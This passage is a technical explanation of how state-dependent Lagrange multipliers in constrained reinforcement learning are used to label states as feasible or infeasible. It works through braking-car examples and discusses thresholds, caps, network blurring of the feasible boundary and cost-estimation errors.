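A long delay in learning produces a larger error. Suppose a feasible state with d = 10 and α = 0.01 has a cost value of 30 for the first 500 updates and 8 after that. Its multiplier climbs from zero to 100, then falls by 0.02 per update and takes another 5,000 updates to return to zero. The multiplier of an infeasible state with δ(s) = 2 also starts at zero and rises by 0.02 per update under the best policy. The feasible state has the larger multiplier until update 2,750, when both multipliers are 55.

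Bohez and colleagues noticed that the multiplier can grow very large depending on how quickly the policy satisfies the constraint. To reduce oscillation, Ma and colleagues wait until the cost value is close to its limit before they start training the multipliers. The delay also keeps the worst early violations from adding to the multipliers.

Seo (2025), in *State-wise Safety in Autonomous Driving via Lagrangian-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained per-state multipliers on a Safety Gym task and recorded their overall level. At one learning rate, it rose steadily from about 200 after 400 epochs to about 500 after 1,000. A fixed threshold would therefore label more states infeasible simply because training ran longer. When Seo varied the starting value, runs that started near 0 and near 20 ended with similar multipliers, but the run that started near 0 reduced the cost less. Seo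 suggests that the policy had already settled into behaviour that responded little to cost by the time the penalty became strong.

A policy can also stay stuck permanently. Suppose the car at 20 m/s and 35 m has an empty lane beside it, so steering would avoid the obstacle, but the learner has only ever adjusted how hard it brakes. If slight steering still ends in a collision, even a heavy penalty won't change the policy. The learner receives the same costs as it would if the lane were blocked, so the multiplier's entire history is identical. No test based on the multiplier's size, growth rate or any other part of that history can tell the feasible state from the infeasible one.

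### Infeasible states that a multiplier misses

The method can also miss an infeasible state if its multiplier receives too few updates or updates that are too small. Because the Lagrangian is an average over starting states, rare ones carry little weight. If an infeasible state has δ(s) = 2 and is the starting state once in 1,000 episodes, then with α = 0.01 its multiplier grows by an average of 0.00002 per update, or 0.2 after 10,000 updates. A state that never occurs in training keeps its initial multiplier. In practice, the algorithm of Ma and colleagues samples from stored experience, which includes states that the robot reached later in an episode. But a policy that learns to avoid infeasible states visits them less often, so their multipliers receive fewer updates.

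The multiplier of an infeasible state can stop growing if the step sizes shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Steps of α/k², for example, add up to only about 1.64α however long training continues, so the multiplier converges to a finite value. The convergence theorems of Ganai and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues rule out such step sizes. Ma and colleagues reduce the multiplier's learning rate linearly from 0.00005 to 0.000005, so its increases in an infeasible state shrink to about a tenth of their earlier size, which can be mistaken for convergence.

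Short training mainly misses states just outside the feasible region. The multiplier of an infeasible state may need up to M/(αδ(s)) updates to increase by M, and this bound grows without limit as δ(s) approaches zero. In the braking task, the car at 9.9 m is just outside the feasible region.

### How the label depends on the cost limit and on chance

Even a perfect multiplier shows only whether some policy can keep the cost value at or below d, which the researcher chooses. Ma and colleagues, for example, converted their 10% limit on dangerous actions into d = 10 by assuming that such actions occur evenly over time.

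Danger is rarely spread evenly over an episode from a particular starting state. Suppose a robot starts among obstacles and can't avoid danger for its first 11 steps, but is safe afterwards. Its cost value is 10.47, so the state is infeasible, although only 1.1% of a 1,000-step episode is dangerous. Another robot is safe for 230 steps and then in danger for the remaining 770. Its cost value is 9.91, so its starting state is feasible, although 77% of the episode is dangerous. The multipliers would correctly diverge in the first case and stay bounded in the second, but neither label matches the 10% rule that the limit was meant to express.

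Randomness in the environment also makes the label depend on the limit, which is why Ganai and colleagues treat feasibility as a probability. For example, the car at 20 m/s and 45 m from an obstacle can stop in time on a dry road. If there is a 2% chance of ice that makes a collision unavoidable, the lowest expected cost is at most 0.02. This is well below a limit of 0.1, so the state is feasible under that limit, but it is infeasible under a limit of zero. With a limit of zero, the multiplier grows forever and correctly marks the state as infeasible, but this doesn't mean that a crash is likely.

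### A constraint that every state can satisfy

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses state-dependent multipliers for a different purpose. Its system, SiLRI, trains robot arms on tasks such as opening a cabinet and inserting a USB plug, and a person takes control when needed. A separate network learns the average human action in each state and how much human actions vary there. The constraint keeps the robot's action close to that average, but allows larger deviations where human actions vary more. In the multiplier update, the squared distance between the two may be at most 6σ + 0.1, where σ is the standard deviation of the human actions.

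Every state is feasible under this constraint. A policy that copies the average human action is strictly safe in all of them, because its distance is always zero, at least 0.1 below the limit. The human model gives an average action even for states that no person has visited, so the robot's policy only has to be able to produce that action. Earlier decisions can't make the constraint impossible to satisfy, because it concerns only the current action.

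The bound R/m therefore applies. SiLRI gives a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step, with γ = 0.97, so returns lie between about −1.7 and 10. Where σ = 0.1, the tolerance is 0.7. If optimisation were exact and value estimates stayed within the range of returns, the multiplier would start to fall before it reached 17. In the reported training runs, the average multiplier rose above 1 early on, while the robot still acted very differently from the human, and then settled near 0.3.

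A large multiplier in SiLRI thus means that the robot hasn't yet learned to imitate people, or that its value estimates favour an action that people consistently avoid. Neither implies that the robot is in danger or that the task has become impossible. The multiplier can be near zero even after the robot has dropped an object out of reach, as long as the robot does roughly what a person would do. Zhao and colleagues warn that the multiplier can become extremely large while the constraint is violated, and they train the multiplier's network 100 times more slowly than the other networks. That growth would be a problem with the optimisation, since the constraint has no infeasible states.

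### When divergence and infeasibility coincide

With exact multipliers, λ(s) diverges exactly when s is infeasible if all of the following hold:

- State s keeps receiving updates, and their step sizes have an infinite sum.
- The learner knows the cost value of its current policy exactly.
- After each update, the learner finds the policy that minimises the Lagrangian over all policies.
- Every feasible state has a strictly safe policy, or there are only finitely many states and actions.

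If only the last condition fails, a feasible state's multiplier may diverge, but more slowly than an infeasible state's, so the growth rate still distinguishes the two. Growth per unit of step size equals the average violation unless the multiplier touches zero. It tends to δ(s) in an infeasible state and to zero or below in a feasible one. Unlike the multiplier's size, this rate doesn't depend on the starting value, and measuring it over a recent stretch of training excludes early violations.

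The growth rate of λ is therefore a better test than its size, but it is only an average of V_c(s) − d, which the learner has already computed. The size also reflects how strongly training has pushed the policy to reduce cost at s. If the policy minimises the Lagrangian for s, the violation times λ cannot exceed R in a feasible state, so a larger product proves that s is infeasible. In the braking task, R is 25, the range of a². At a distance of 8 m, the violation settles at 20, so λ must exceed 1.25 to prove infeasibility, which takes about 45 updates. At 9.9 m, the violation is 1, so λ must exceed 25, which takes about 24,500 updates.

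The proof depends on the learner finding the best policy for each λ, which no method for training policy networks guarantees. A car that has only learned to brake would eventually exceed the bound even with an empty lane beside it. Without that guarantee, training costs can show that a state is feasible but not that it is infeasible. A single policy with V_c(s) ≤ d proves that s is feasible, however large its multiplier has become.

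## How is the size of a multiplier turned into a feasibility label?

In theory, the multiplier of an infeasible state goes to infinity, but in a real training run every multiplier is finite. To label states by multiplier size, a researcher has to choose a threshold above which a multiplier counts as infinite. Ma and colleagues choose one threshold for all the states in a task.

### Three labels

Their scheme sorts states into three groups. They describe the relation as approximate.

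| Multiplier λ(s) | Constraint at s under the best policy | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | satisfied with room to spare | inside the feasible region |
| Positive and finite | exactly tight | on the boundary of the feasible region |
| "Infinite", meaning above the threshold | violated, as it is under every policy | infeasible |

The middle label is misleading because the group consists of states in which safety reduces the reward, and these may be far from the boundary. A positive multiplier means that the constraint is tight for the policy with the highest reward, but a more cautious policy may satisfy it by a wide margin. In the one-decision braking task, the car at 10 m/s and 20 m from the obstacle has a multiplier of 0.125, although it can stop in 10 m. The reward in this task is highest without braking, so every moving car that can stop has a positive multiplier, and the scheme would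 place all of them on the boundary.

The first two labels also need a cutoff between them. Yu and colleagues keep the output of their multiplier network positive by passing it through the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which gets close to zero (about 0.007 at x = −5) but never reaches it. Ma and colleagues specify a threshold only for the upper end.

### The gradient-ratio threshold

Ma and colleagues derive their threshold from the condition for a constrained optimum. If the constraint at s is tight, any small change to the policy that raises the reward value must also raise the cost value, and the multiplier is the rate of exchange between the two. For a single state, with gradients taken with respect to the policy's parameters,

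∇V(s) = λ*(s) · ∇V_c(s), so λ*(s) = |∇V(s)| / |∇V_c(s)|,

where λ*(s) is the optimal multiplier. They divide the average size of the reward gradient by the average size of the cost gradient and use the result as the threshold. In their Safety Gym tasks it was 2.

This rule adapts to the overall units of a task. In another set of tasks, where simulated robots walk under a speed limit, Ma and colleagues multiply all rewards by 0.2. This divides both the gradient ratio and every finite multiplier by five.

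The rule is weak because it estimates a typical finite multiplier, while a threshold should exceed the largest one. The ratio of the two averages is a weighted average of the individual ratios, with the cost gradients as weights. If the averages are taken over feasible states with tight constraints, the ratio lies between the smallest and largest multipliers of those states. Unless these multipliers are all equal, at least one feasible state has a multiplier above the threshold.

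The rule can label a feasible state infeasible, as two cars in the braking task show. The first travels at 10 m/s and is 10 m from the obstacle, so it must brake at 5 m/s², and its multiplier is 0.5. The second travels at 2 m/s and is 0.5 m away, so it must brake at 4 m/s², and its multiplier is 8. The gradient of a², where a is the deceleration, is 2a, which gives 10 and 8 for the two cars. The gradient of the constraint has size 2D, where D is the distance to the obstacle, which gives 20 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 9/10.5, or about 0.86. The second car's multiplier exceeds this, so the rule labels the car infeasible although it can stop in 0.4 m.

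Other states in the sample also shift the threshold. Where the constraint is slack, the best policy maximises reward, so the reward gradient is zero, which lowers the ratio. In an infeasible state with a large multiplier, the policy may have reduced cost so far that the cost gradient is nearly zero while the reward gradient isn't, which raises the ratio. The condition holds in each state only if the policy can change there without changing in other states. With a shared policy network, only the sum over all states has to balance.

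Ma and colleagues call the average ratio the simplest choice and leave a more careful design to future work. In another draft of their paper, they give no threshold in the corresponding passage and interpret a high multiplier as a sign that the constraint is active and the robot may face risk, which matches the middle label rather than the third. Two later papers with some of the same authors cap the multiplier instead of refining the threshold.

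### One threshold for every state

No fixed threshold can label every state correctly in the braking task as written, even with exact multipliers and a converged policy. The optimal multiplier of a feasible state with speed v and distance D to the obstacle is v²/(2D²), so it depends only on D/v, the time the car would take to reach the obstacle at its current speed. The car at 2 m/s and 0.5 m would arrive in a quarter of a second, so its multiplier is 8. On the boundary of the feasible region, v² equals 10D and the multiplier is 5/D, which is 0.125 at 40 m, 0.5 at 10 m and 50 at 10 cm. Because 5/D grows without limit as D shrinks, any fixed threshold is exceeded by the multipliers of some feasible states close to the obstacle.

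An infeasible state's multiplier eventually passes any threshold, but it can take a long time. The table compares the slow car, which can stop, with the car at 10 m/s and 9.9 m, which can't. Both multipliers start at zero, with α = 0.001.

| Updates | v = 2, D = 0.5 (feasible) | v = 10, D = 9.9 (infeasible) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 3.15 | 1.48 |
| 5,000 | 7.34 | 5.48 |
| 10,000 | 7.95 | 10.48 |

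The multiplier for the fast car, which cannot stop in time, soon passes 0.5, the value for the boundary state at 10 m. It then grows by only 0.001 per update, so it takes about 7,500 more updates to reach 8. From about update 170 to update 7,300, the slow car has the larger multiplier, even though it can stop. A threshold of 1 permanently mislabels the slow car as infeasible, while a threshold of 9 mislabels the fast car as feasible for more than 8,000 updates.

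### Rescaling the constraint

Dividing the constraint by 2D solves this problem. It becomes

v²/(2D) − a ≤ 0,

which requires the car to brake at least as hard as it must to stop in time. Exactly the same decelerations satisfy it, so the feasible region and the best policy stay the same. The Lagrangian is now a² + λ(v²/(2D) − a), and its minimum is at a = λ/2, up to the limit of 5. The optimal multiplier is therefore 2a*, where a* is the deceleration the car needs. It equals 10 at every boundary state, whatever the speed and distance, and less than 10 at every other feasible state. In infeasible states it grows past 10 and never stops. After convergence, a single threshold just above 10 separates the two groups.

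Rescaling also allows faster training. In the original form, dual ascent is stable at a feasible state only if the step size α is below 1/D². A step size of 0.001 is too large at 40 m, where the multiplier would swing back and forth without settling. In the rescaled form, the multiplier responds at the same rate in every state, and α can be 1. The multiplier for the infeasible car at 9.9 m then passes 10 after 7 updates and 11 after about 27, while the multiplier for a feasible state never exceeds 10.

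Multiplying the constraint at s by a positive number c(s) divides the optimal multiplier of a feasible state by c(s), because only the product of the two affects the policy. In an infeasible state, the same scaling multiplies the multiplier's growth per update by c(s). For example, expressing every cost in a unit ten times larger makes c(s) = 0.1 in every state. Finite multipliers then become ten times larger and diverging ones grow ten times more slowly, so an infeasible state takes 100 times as many updates to overtake a feasible one. A step size 100 times larger would compensate exactly, but no single step size can do so if c(s) differs from state to state.

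The size of a multiplier is meaningful only relative to the scale of its constraint. The braking task has a natural scale because the formula gives how strongly braking affects the constraint in each state. A learner without a model would have to estimate this effect from its value networks.

Another option would be to compare each multiplier with the gradient ratio of its own state instead of the average. In the original braking task, this ratio is a/D when gradients are taken with respect to the deceleration. It equals the multiplier in every feasible state, and in an infeasible state the multiplier outgrows it once the car is braking fully. But this works only because the deceleration has a hard limit. If the safest action lies between the limits, as the safest steering angle might, the cost gradient shrinks as the policy approaches that action, and the ratio grows along with the multiplier.

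Ma and colleagues' original Lagrangian adds up the constraint terms of all feasible starting states. A learner that samples starting states can estimate only averages, so they scale each constraint by the probability of its starting state, and they prove that this doesn't change the best policy. The scaling also makes it more reasonable to use one threshold for all states. In the plain sum, the reward from a rare state is weighted by the state's small probability but the constraint isn't, so a state that starts one episode in 1,000 could have a multiplier of 0.002 when the exchange rate is 2. In the average, the probability multiplies both terms and cancels.

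### Capping the multiplier

The cap λ_max keeps the Lagrangian finite. It also supports the convergence proof of Yu and colleagues, because the multiplier amplifies the random error in each policy update and the proof requires that error to stay bounded.

With a cap, "infinite" has a natural practical meaning, because the multiplier of an infeasible state climbs to λ_max and stays there. But unlike a threshold, a cap also limits the penalty on the policy. Suppose λ_max is 2 in the original braking task. The car at 2 m/s and 0.5 m then brakes at λD = 1 m/s² and hits the obstacle at about 1.7 m/s, although braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it. A threshold of 2 would have mislabeled this state as infeasible without limiting the car's braking.

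A second method with a cap, FAC-SIS, comes from Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*. It learns a policy together with a safety index φ(s), a function that should be low in safe states and high in dangerous ones. In their robot tasks, the index rises as the robot gets closer to an obstacle and as it approaches faster. Each action must satisfy

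φ(s′) < max(φ(s) − η, 0),

where s′ is the next state and η ≥ 0 is the required decrease. If the index is high, the action must lower it, and if it is low, the action must keep it from rising above zero. A state is infeasible here if no action meets this condition. Since φ is part of the constraint, training can change which states are infeasible, and FAC-SIS uses this to find an index for which every state the robot meets has a safe action.

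Write g(s) for the violation φ(s′) − max(φ(s) − η, 0) under the current best policy. The natural loss for the index is the average violation, counting only positive values:

J(φ) = average of max(0, g(s)).

Their Lemma 6 connects this loss to the Lagrangian. It assumes that λ_max is larger than the optimal multiplier of every state with a safe action. The proof treats the two kinds of state separately:

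- If s has a safe action, complementary slackness gives λ(s)g(s) = 0. The violation is not positive, so s adds nothing to J either.
- If s has no safe action, g(s) is positive and the multiplier rises to the cap. Its term in the Lagrangian is λ_max · g(s), which is λ_max times its contribution to J.

Averaging over all states gives

Lagrangian = λ_max · J(φ) − (average reward value).

With the policy held fixed, the reward term doesn't depend on φ, so lowering the Lagrangian by adjusting the index is the same as lowering the average violation. The policy and the index can therefore share one objective. (The equivalence holds for small adjustments. Two indices with zero violation can lead to policies with different rewards, and then the Lagrangian favours one of them although J is equal for both.)

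The multipliers weight the updates of the index, so states at the cap influence it most, and FAC-SIS does not need to label them. In a simple navigation task, Ma, Liu and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories with each index. With the initial index, 15% of trajectories reached an infeasible state, compared with 1% for the learned index and 30% for a hand-designed one.

The formula in Lemma 6 holds even if the cap λ_max is too low, because for any policy, the largest value of λg(s) with λ between 0 and λ_max is λ_max · max(0, g(s)). But its interpretation fails with a low cap. The penalty is then too weak to make the policy take safe actions in some states that have them, so those states also end up at the cap. J includes their violations too, and training changes the index to suit a policy that isn't careful enough.

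### How large does the cap have to be?

Lemma 6 requires a cap, λ_max, above the largest optimal multiplier of any feasible state. Finding that multiplier would require knowing which states are feasible and solving the constrained problem in all of them, which is what the algorithm is supposed to do. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Ma, Liu and colleagues list a value of λ_max among their training settings.

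The same unknown number appears in penalty methods. After maximising over a capped multiplier, the Lagrangian is the negative reward plus λ_max times the positive part of the violation, so an ideal capped multiplier has the same effect on the policy as a fixed penalty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use such a penalty directly in *SafeRL-Kit*, a software toolkit for autonomous driving. They state the classical theorem that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if the penalty is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. In practice, they recommend a penalty above 5 and a search over several values. In their experiments, the cost sometimes did not fall when the penalty was too small, while sufficiently large penalties gave almost identical results.

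Their fixed penalty performed about as well as Feasible Actor-Critic. In a driving simulator with traffic, it reached the destination in 73% of episodes, compared with 68% for Feasible Actor-Critic, but its average cost per episode was higher (4.3 compared with 3.3). It also avoids the oscillations of a multiplier network, whose learning rate strongly affected the results of Feasible Actor-Critic. A researcher who needs only a safe policy may therefore have little reason to train state-dependent multipliers, but a single fixed penalty can't label states as feasible or infeasible.

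The search over penalties also suggests a way to test the labels, which is to raise the cap and continue training. If the new cap is high enough, the multipliers of feasible states should level off below it, while those of infeasible states should rise until they reach it. A feasible state whose optimal multiplier exceeds even the new cap would still look infeasible.

Optimisation theory gives an upper bound on the optimal multiplier of a feasible state. Let V* be the reward value of the best safe policy from s, and take any strictly safe policy with cost value d − m and reward value V′. At the optimal multiplier, and assuming a zero duality gap, no policy has a smaller Lagrangian than the best safe policy, for which it equals −V*. Therefore

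−V* ≤ −V′ − λ*m, so λ* ≤ (V* − V′)/m.

The multiplier is at most the reward lost by taking a strictly feasible action, divided by the slack that action leaves in the constraint. For the car at 10 m/s and 20 m, full braking raises a² from 6.25 to 25 and leaves a slack of 100, so the bound is 18.75/100 = 0.1875, compared with a true value of 0.125.

The reward at stake is usually unknown too. Replacing it with R, the range of the return, gives the looser bound R/m from the previous section, which goes to infinity as the state approaches the boundary of the feasible region. At a speed of 10 m/s and a distance of 10.1 m, full braking leaves a slack of 1 and the bound is 25, while the true multiplier is 0.49. At 10.01 m the bound is 250, but the true multiplier has hardly changed.

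In other tasks the true multiplier also goes to infinity. If the lane-keeping example from the previous section allows x² ≤ ε instead of x² ≤ 0, the optimal multiplier is 1/(2√ε), which is 50 for ε = 0.0001 and 500 for ε = 0.000001. If the states of a task differ continuously in how much slack they leave in the constraint, there may be no largest multiplier, in which case no finite cap meets the condition of Lemma 6.

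A researcher can still choose a cap by deciding how large a violation, m₀, to tolerate. With λ_max = R/m₀, every feasible state with a slack of more than m₀ has an optimal multiplier below the cap. In feasible states with less slack, the multiplier may reach the cap, but the policy violates the constraint by at most m₀ if the learner finds the best policy for each multiplier. A multiplier that stays at the cap then means the state is either infeasible or feasible with a slack of at most m₀.

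Such precision requires long training. With R = 100 and m₀ = 0.1, the cap is 1,000. At α = 0.01, the multiplier of an infeasible state with a least violation of 0.1 may gain 0.001 per update, so it can need a million updates to reach the cap. Halving both m₀ and the least violation doubles the cap and halves the growth per update, so the number of updates needed quadruples.

### What the labels are for

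Ma and colleagues use the labels mainly to interpret what a trained robot does, for example why it turns away and waits for moving obstacles to pass. They argue that the cost value alone isn't enough for this interpretation. If V_c(s) is above d, the state may be infeasible or the policy may need improvement. A designer has to keep the robot from getting into an infeasible state, whereas more training may help if the policy is at fault.

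Zhang and colleagues also use multipliers for interpretation and report that theirs are well calibrated for identifying risk. A graded measure of risk needs no threshold, but it still depends on the scale of the constraint. For most of the first 7,300 updates in the braking table, ranking by multiplier would make the car that can stop look riskier than the car that can't.

Ma and colleagues also suggest that the multiplier network could help design rules for safe exploration, though they don't test any. A simple rule would forbid actions that lead to states labelled infeasible. But exploration needs these labels early in training, when the multipliers of infeasible states have had little time to grow. Yu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their own method, which aims for safety after convergence. It causes more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the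 feasible region. A false infeasible label could also be hard to correct, because a robot that avoids a state collects no further evidence about it.

The third use is in training, where Ma and colleagues warn that continuing to optimise infeasible starting states damages performance. One reason is that an infeasible state can lead to feasible ones. Suppose a tenth of episodes start at A, where a cost of 12 is unavoidable and the limit is 10, and then continue to B. The rest start at B. From there, a shortcut earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, and a detour earns 6 at a cost of 1. Both routes are well within the limit for episodes that start at B, so B has a multiplier of zero and the shortcut is the better choice.

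State A is infeasible, so its multiplier keeps growing. The detour would reduce A's cost by 3, and episodes start at A with probability 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the detour therefore adds 0.3 · λ(A) to the Lagrangian and subtracts 4 in lost reward. Once λ(A) exceeds 13.3, the policy takes the detour in every episode, including the 90% that start at B. The constraint at A remains violated, and the reward falls from 10 to 6.

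A cap of 10 would preserve the shortcut, but it might be too low for feasible states elsewhere that need larger multipliers. A label would let the designer treat the two groups differently, for example by giving infeasible states a moderate fixed penalty and leaving the other multipliers uncapped.

This conflict depends on how the constraint measures harm. Yu and colleagues assume in a proof that a learner can optimise feasible and infeasible starting states separately. This assumption fails for the cumulative costs in this example, because everything that happens after B adds to A's total. Their safety value, however, depends only on the worst moment of a trajectory, so once that moment has passed, the choice between safe routes no longer affects the value.

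Their practical algorithm weakens the conflict further because it updates the action at each state with that state's own multiplier and treats later actions as fixed. λ(A) therefore affects the choice at B only through the policy network's shared weights.

Using labels during training makes false alarms more dangerous than misses. If the learner misses an infeasible state, the policy may lose reward for no benefit, as in the example. If it labels a feasible state infeasible and weakens the penalty there, training may no longer push the policy to satisfy a constraint it could have met. The violations then continue and appear to support the label.

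## How does a neural network blur the boundary of the feasible region?

In a multiplier network, all states share one set of weights, so a change that raises λ(s) also changes the multipliers of other states. The proof of Ma and colleagues' corollary does not account for this. It uses the gradient of the multiplier's objective at an infeasible state s, (V_c(s) − d) · ∇λ(s), where ∇λ(s) lists how strongly λ(s) responds to each weight. According to the proof, this gradient is always greater than zero and therefore drives λ(s) to infinity. But the gradient has tens of thousands of components, typically some positive and some negative, and it gives the change in the weights, not in λ(s).

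If s were the only state in training, the conclusion would nearly follow. A step of size β would change λ(s) by about β(V_c(s) − d) · |∇λ(s)|², which is positive unless the gradient is zero. But Ma and colleagues use a batch of 256 states for each step, and the other 255 also change λ(s).

### How an update at one state reaches another

Dual ascent on the weights adds β times the average of (V_c(s′) − d) · ∇λ(s′) over the sampled states s′. For a small step, multiplying this change by ∇λ(s) gives the effect on λ(s):

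change in λ(s) ≈ β · average over s′ of [ K(s, s′) · (V_c(s′) − d) ], where K(s, s′) = ∇λ(s) · ∇λ(s′).

K(s, s′), the neural tangent kernel, measures how much the two gradients overlap. It is large if λ(s) and λ(s′) depend on the same weights in the same way, as they usually do for similar states. So λ(s) responds to a weighted average of the violations at all sampled states, not only to the violation at s.

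Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derived the same formula for networks that predict the return of each action, with the prediction error in place of the violation. They warn that strong overlaps can make training unstable, and that predictions for rarely sampled inputs change mainly through generalisation from other inputs. Both problems also apply to multipliers. If an update pushes a prediction too high, its error changes and later updates push it back. Multipliers lack this correction because their updates depend on the cost value and not on the multiplier itself, so a multiplier that is too high comes down only if the policy leaves slack in the constraint.

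Two cars from the one-decision braking task show the effect. Both travel at 10 m/s and brake fully, so their violation at distance D is 100 − 10D. The car at 10.1 m can stop, with a slack of 1, but the car at 9.8 m can't, and its violation is 2. Suppose each car has a self-weight K(s, s) of 1, the overlap between them is 0.8, and every update uses both. The feasible car's multiplier then changes by −1 + 0.8 · 2 = 0.6 times the step size, so it rises even though the car satisfies its constraint. The table also includes an infeasible car at 9.95 m, whose violation is only 0.5, and gives all changes in multiples of the step size.

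| Infeasible car at | Feasible car, separate multipliers | Feasible car, network | Infeasible car, separate multipliers | Infeasible car, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 m | −1 | +0.6 | +2 | +1.2 |
| 9.95 m | −1 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

With the infeasible car at 9.8 m, the error persists as long as the overlap stays the same. Full braking gives the feasible car its largest slack, so a higher penalty can't increase it, and the feasible car's multiplier grows forever. This couldn't happen with separate multipliers, because a strictly safe policy guarantees that the feasible car's multiplier eventually falls.

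With the infeasible car at 9.95 m, both multipliers fall at first. Once the feasible car's multiplier is low enough, the driver brakes less hard and the slack shrinks. At a slack of 0.4, the feasible car's multiplier stops changing, because −0.4 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0. The infeasible car's multiplier then rises by 0.5 − 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.18 per update, about a third of the rate with separate multipliers. It still diverges, but the feasible car keeps more slack than its constraint requires.

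Blurring affects rare states most, because the average weights each state by how often it occurs. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is an infeasible state with a violation of 2, and the rest are feasible states with a slack of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.8 with it. The infeasible state contributes +0.002 to its own update and the feasible states contribute about −0.08, so the network's output for that state falls, whereas a separate multiplier would slowly grow.

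These calculations describe single small steps and can't predict a whole training run. Achiam and colleagues stress that both the overlaps and the data change between steps. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) adds that kernel analysis normally assumes conditions that reinforcement learning doesn't meet, such as gradients computed over a full dataset instead of batches.

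Updating the policy network at one state likewise changes its output at others. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) studies this effect, which it calls churn, in both value and policy networks, and traces it mainly to the kernel and to the errors or gradients that drive learning. A heavy penalty at infeasible states can therefore also change how the policy acts in nearby feasible states.

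### The transition band

Even without these side effects, a network couldn't reproduce the true multiplier at the boundary. At 10 m/s, the smallest optimal multiplier is 0.5 for a car 10 m from the obstacle, but goes to infinity for a car slightly closer. A cap of λ_max = 100 turns this into a jump from 0.5 to 100, but a network's output is continuous. If the output changes by at most L per metre, the transition band must be at least roughly λ_max/L metres wide, which is 2 m for L = 50.

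The training data determine where the band lies. Shifting the band away from the obstacle raises the multiplier of every car in it, which increases the Lagrangian as long as the band's average violation is positive. Dual ascent therefore stops moving the band when the violations of the infeasible cars in it cancel the slacks of the feasible ones. Almost every car in the band has a multiplier high enough for full braking, so the violation is again 100 − 10D. If training samples all distances equally often, the band runs from 9 to 11 m. A threshold of 2, the value Ma and colleagues used in their robot tasks, would then label every car closer than 10.97 m infeasible, including those between 10 and 10.97 m, which can stop.

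If infeasible cars appear only a quarter as often as feasible ones, the band runs from 8.67 to 10.67 m instead, and the multiplier at the true boundary drops from 50 to 33. The same threshold now has a smaller error, but a threshold of 50, which was exact before, misses the infeasible cars between 9.67 and 10 m.

Separate multipliers also blur the boundary at first, but it sharpens with training. At α = 0.001, an infeasible car's multiplier grows by about 0.001 · (100 − 10D) per update. After k updates, the infeasible cars still below the cap occupy a strip about 10,000/k metres wide, which is 2 m after 5,000 updates and 0.1 m after 100,000. A network's band narrows only if training also makes the network steeper, and strong overlaps slow that steepening. For the cars at 9.8 and 10.1 m, the difference between separate multipliers grows by 3 times the step size per update, but in the network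 it grows by only 0.6 times the step size.

A higher cap widens the band. With λ_max = 1,000 and the same L, the band would be 20 m wide, so a cap that is safer for the policy can make the boundary harder to locate.

Yu and colleagues' convergence theorem rules out a perfectly sharp boundary. Their algorithm moves the network's weights back into a bounded set whenever an update takes them outside it. On a bounded state space, bounded weights limit how large the multiplier can get and, for ordinary networks, how steeply it can change between states. The multiplier therefore can't diverge, and the band can't shrink to zero width.

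### Errors in the learned cost value

The update also needs V_c(s), which another network has to estimate. Under the safest policy, V_c(s) − d is close to zero near the boundary, so a small estimation error there can reverse the direction of the update. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why such errors matter more for costs than for rewards. A reward estimate can be far off and still rank actions correctly, but the multiplier update compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit. The best multiplier is infinite if the estimate is above the limit and zero if it is below.

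Dual ascent adds up these errors in the cost estimate. Take a feasible state whose lowest cost value is 9.8, with d = 10 and α = 0.01. If the estimate is always 0.5 too high, the estimated violation is 0.3 and the multiplier grows by 0.003 per update. It reaches 30 after 10,000 updates, although the estimate is only about 5% off. If the estimate is always 0.5 too low at an infeasible state whose lowest cost value is 10.3, the constraint appears to be met with a slack of 0.2, and the multiplier falls to zero. Random errors do much less harm because they partly cancel. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 would typically shift the multiplier by about 0.5 over the same 10,000 updates.

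The growth rate of the multiplier has the same bias, although it is otherwise a better test than the multiplier's size. At an infeasible state, the growth rate tends to δ(s) plus the error, which longer training doesn't remove. In the braking task at 10 m/s, a constant error of 5 in the violation moves the apparent boundary by half a metre.

Wu and colleagues also give a reason to expect errors to persist. A policy that minimises estimated cost tends to choose actions whose cost the network underestimates. Suppose an infeasible state has two actions, each with a true cost value of 10.2, and each estimate is independently 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal probability. At least one estimate is too low with probability 3/4, so the lower of the two averages 10.2 − 0.25 = 9.95. The state therefore appears feasible on average, even though neither estimate is biased. With five such actions,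 the average falls to 9.73.

To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues trained SAC-Lagrangian, an algorithm with a single multiplier that learns from stored experience, and compared its cost estimates with the average cost of 100 test episodes. It severely underestimated costs on both example tasks and satisfied the constraint poorly. With state-dependent multipliers, underestimation could be worst in infeasible states, because a large λ(s) pushes the policy most strongly toward actions whose costs are underestimated.

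To correct this, they train several cost networks and use the average estimate plus a multiple of the standard deviation. This produced estimates above the true cost, so a feasibility label based on them would mark some feasible states as infeasible rather than miss infeasible ones. In their 2026 paper on the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM), Zhang and colleagues take the higher of two cost estimates for the same purpose. In the example above, the higher of two estimates of a single action would average 0.25 too high, so a feasible state with a slack of 0.2 would appear infeasible. Ma and colleagues train two reward networks but only one cost network.

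Another solution is to use observed costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that bias in the learned cost value prevented its robots from learning safe policies, and that standard corrections didn't help. Its algorithm therefore uses the actual total cost of each training episode to adjust its single multiplier. Per-state multipliers would need such a total for every state, and in a continuous environment a robot rarely visits exactly the same state twice.

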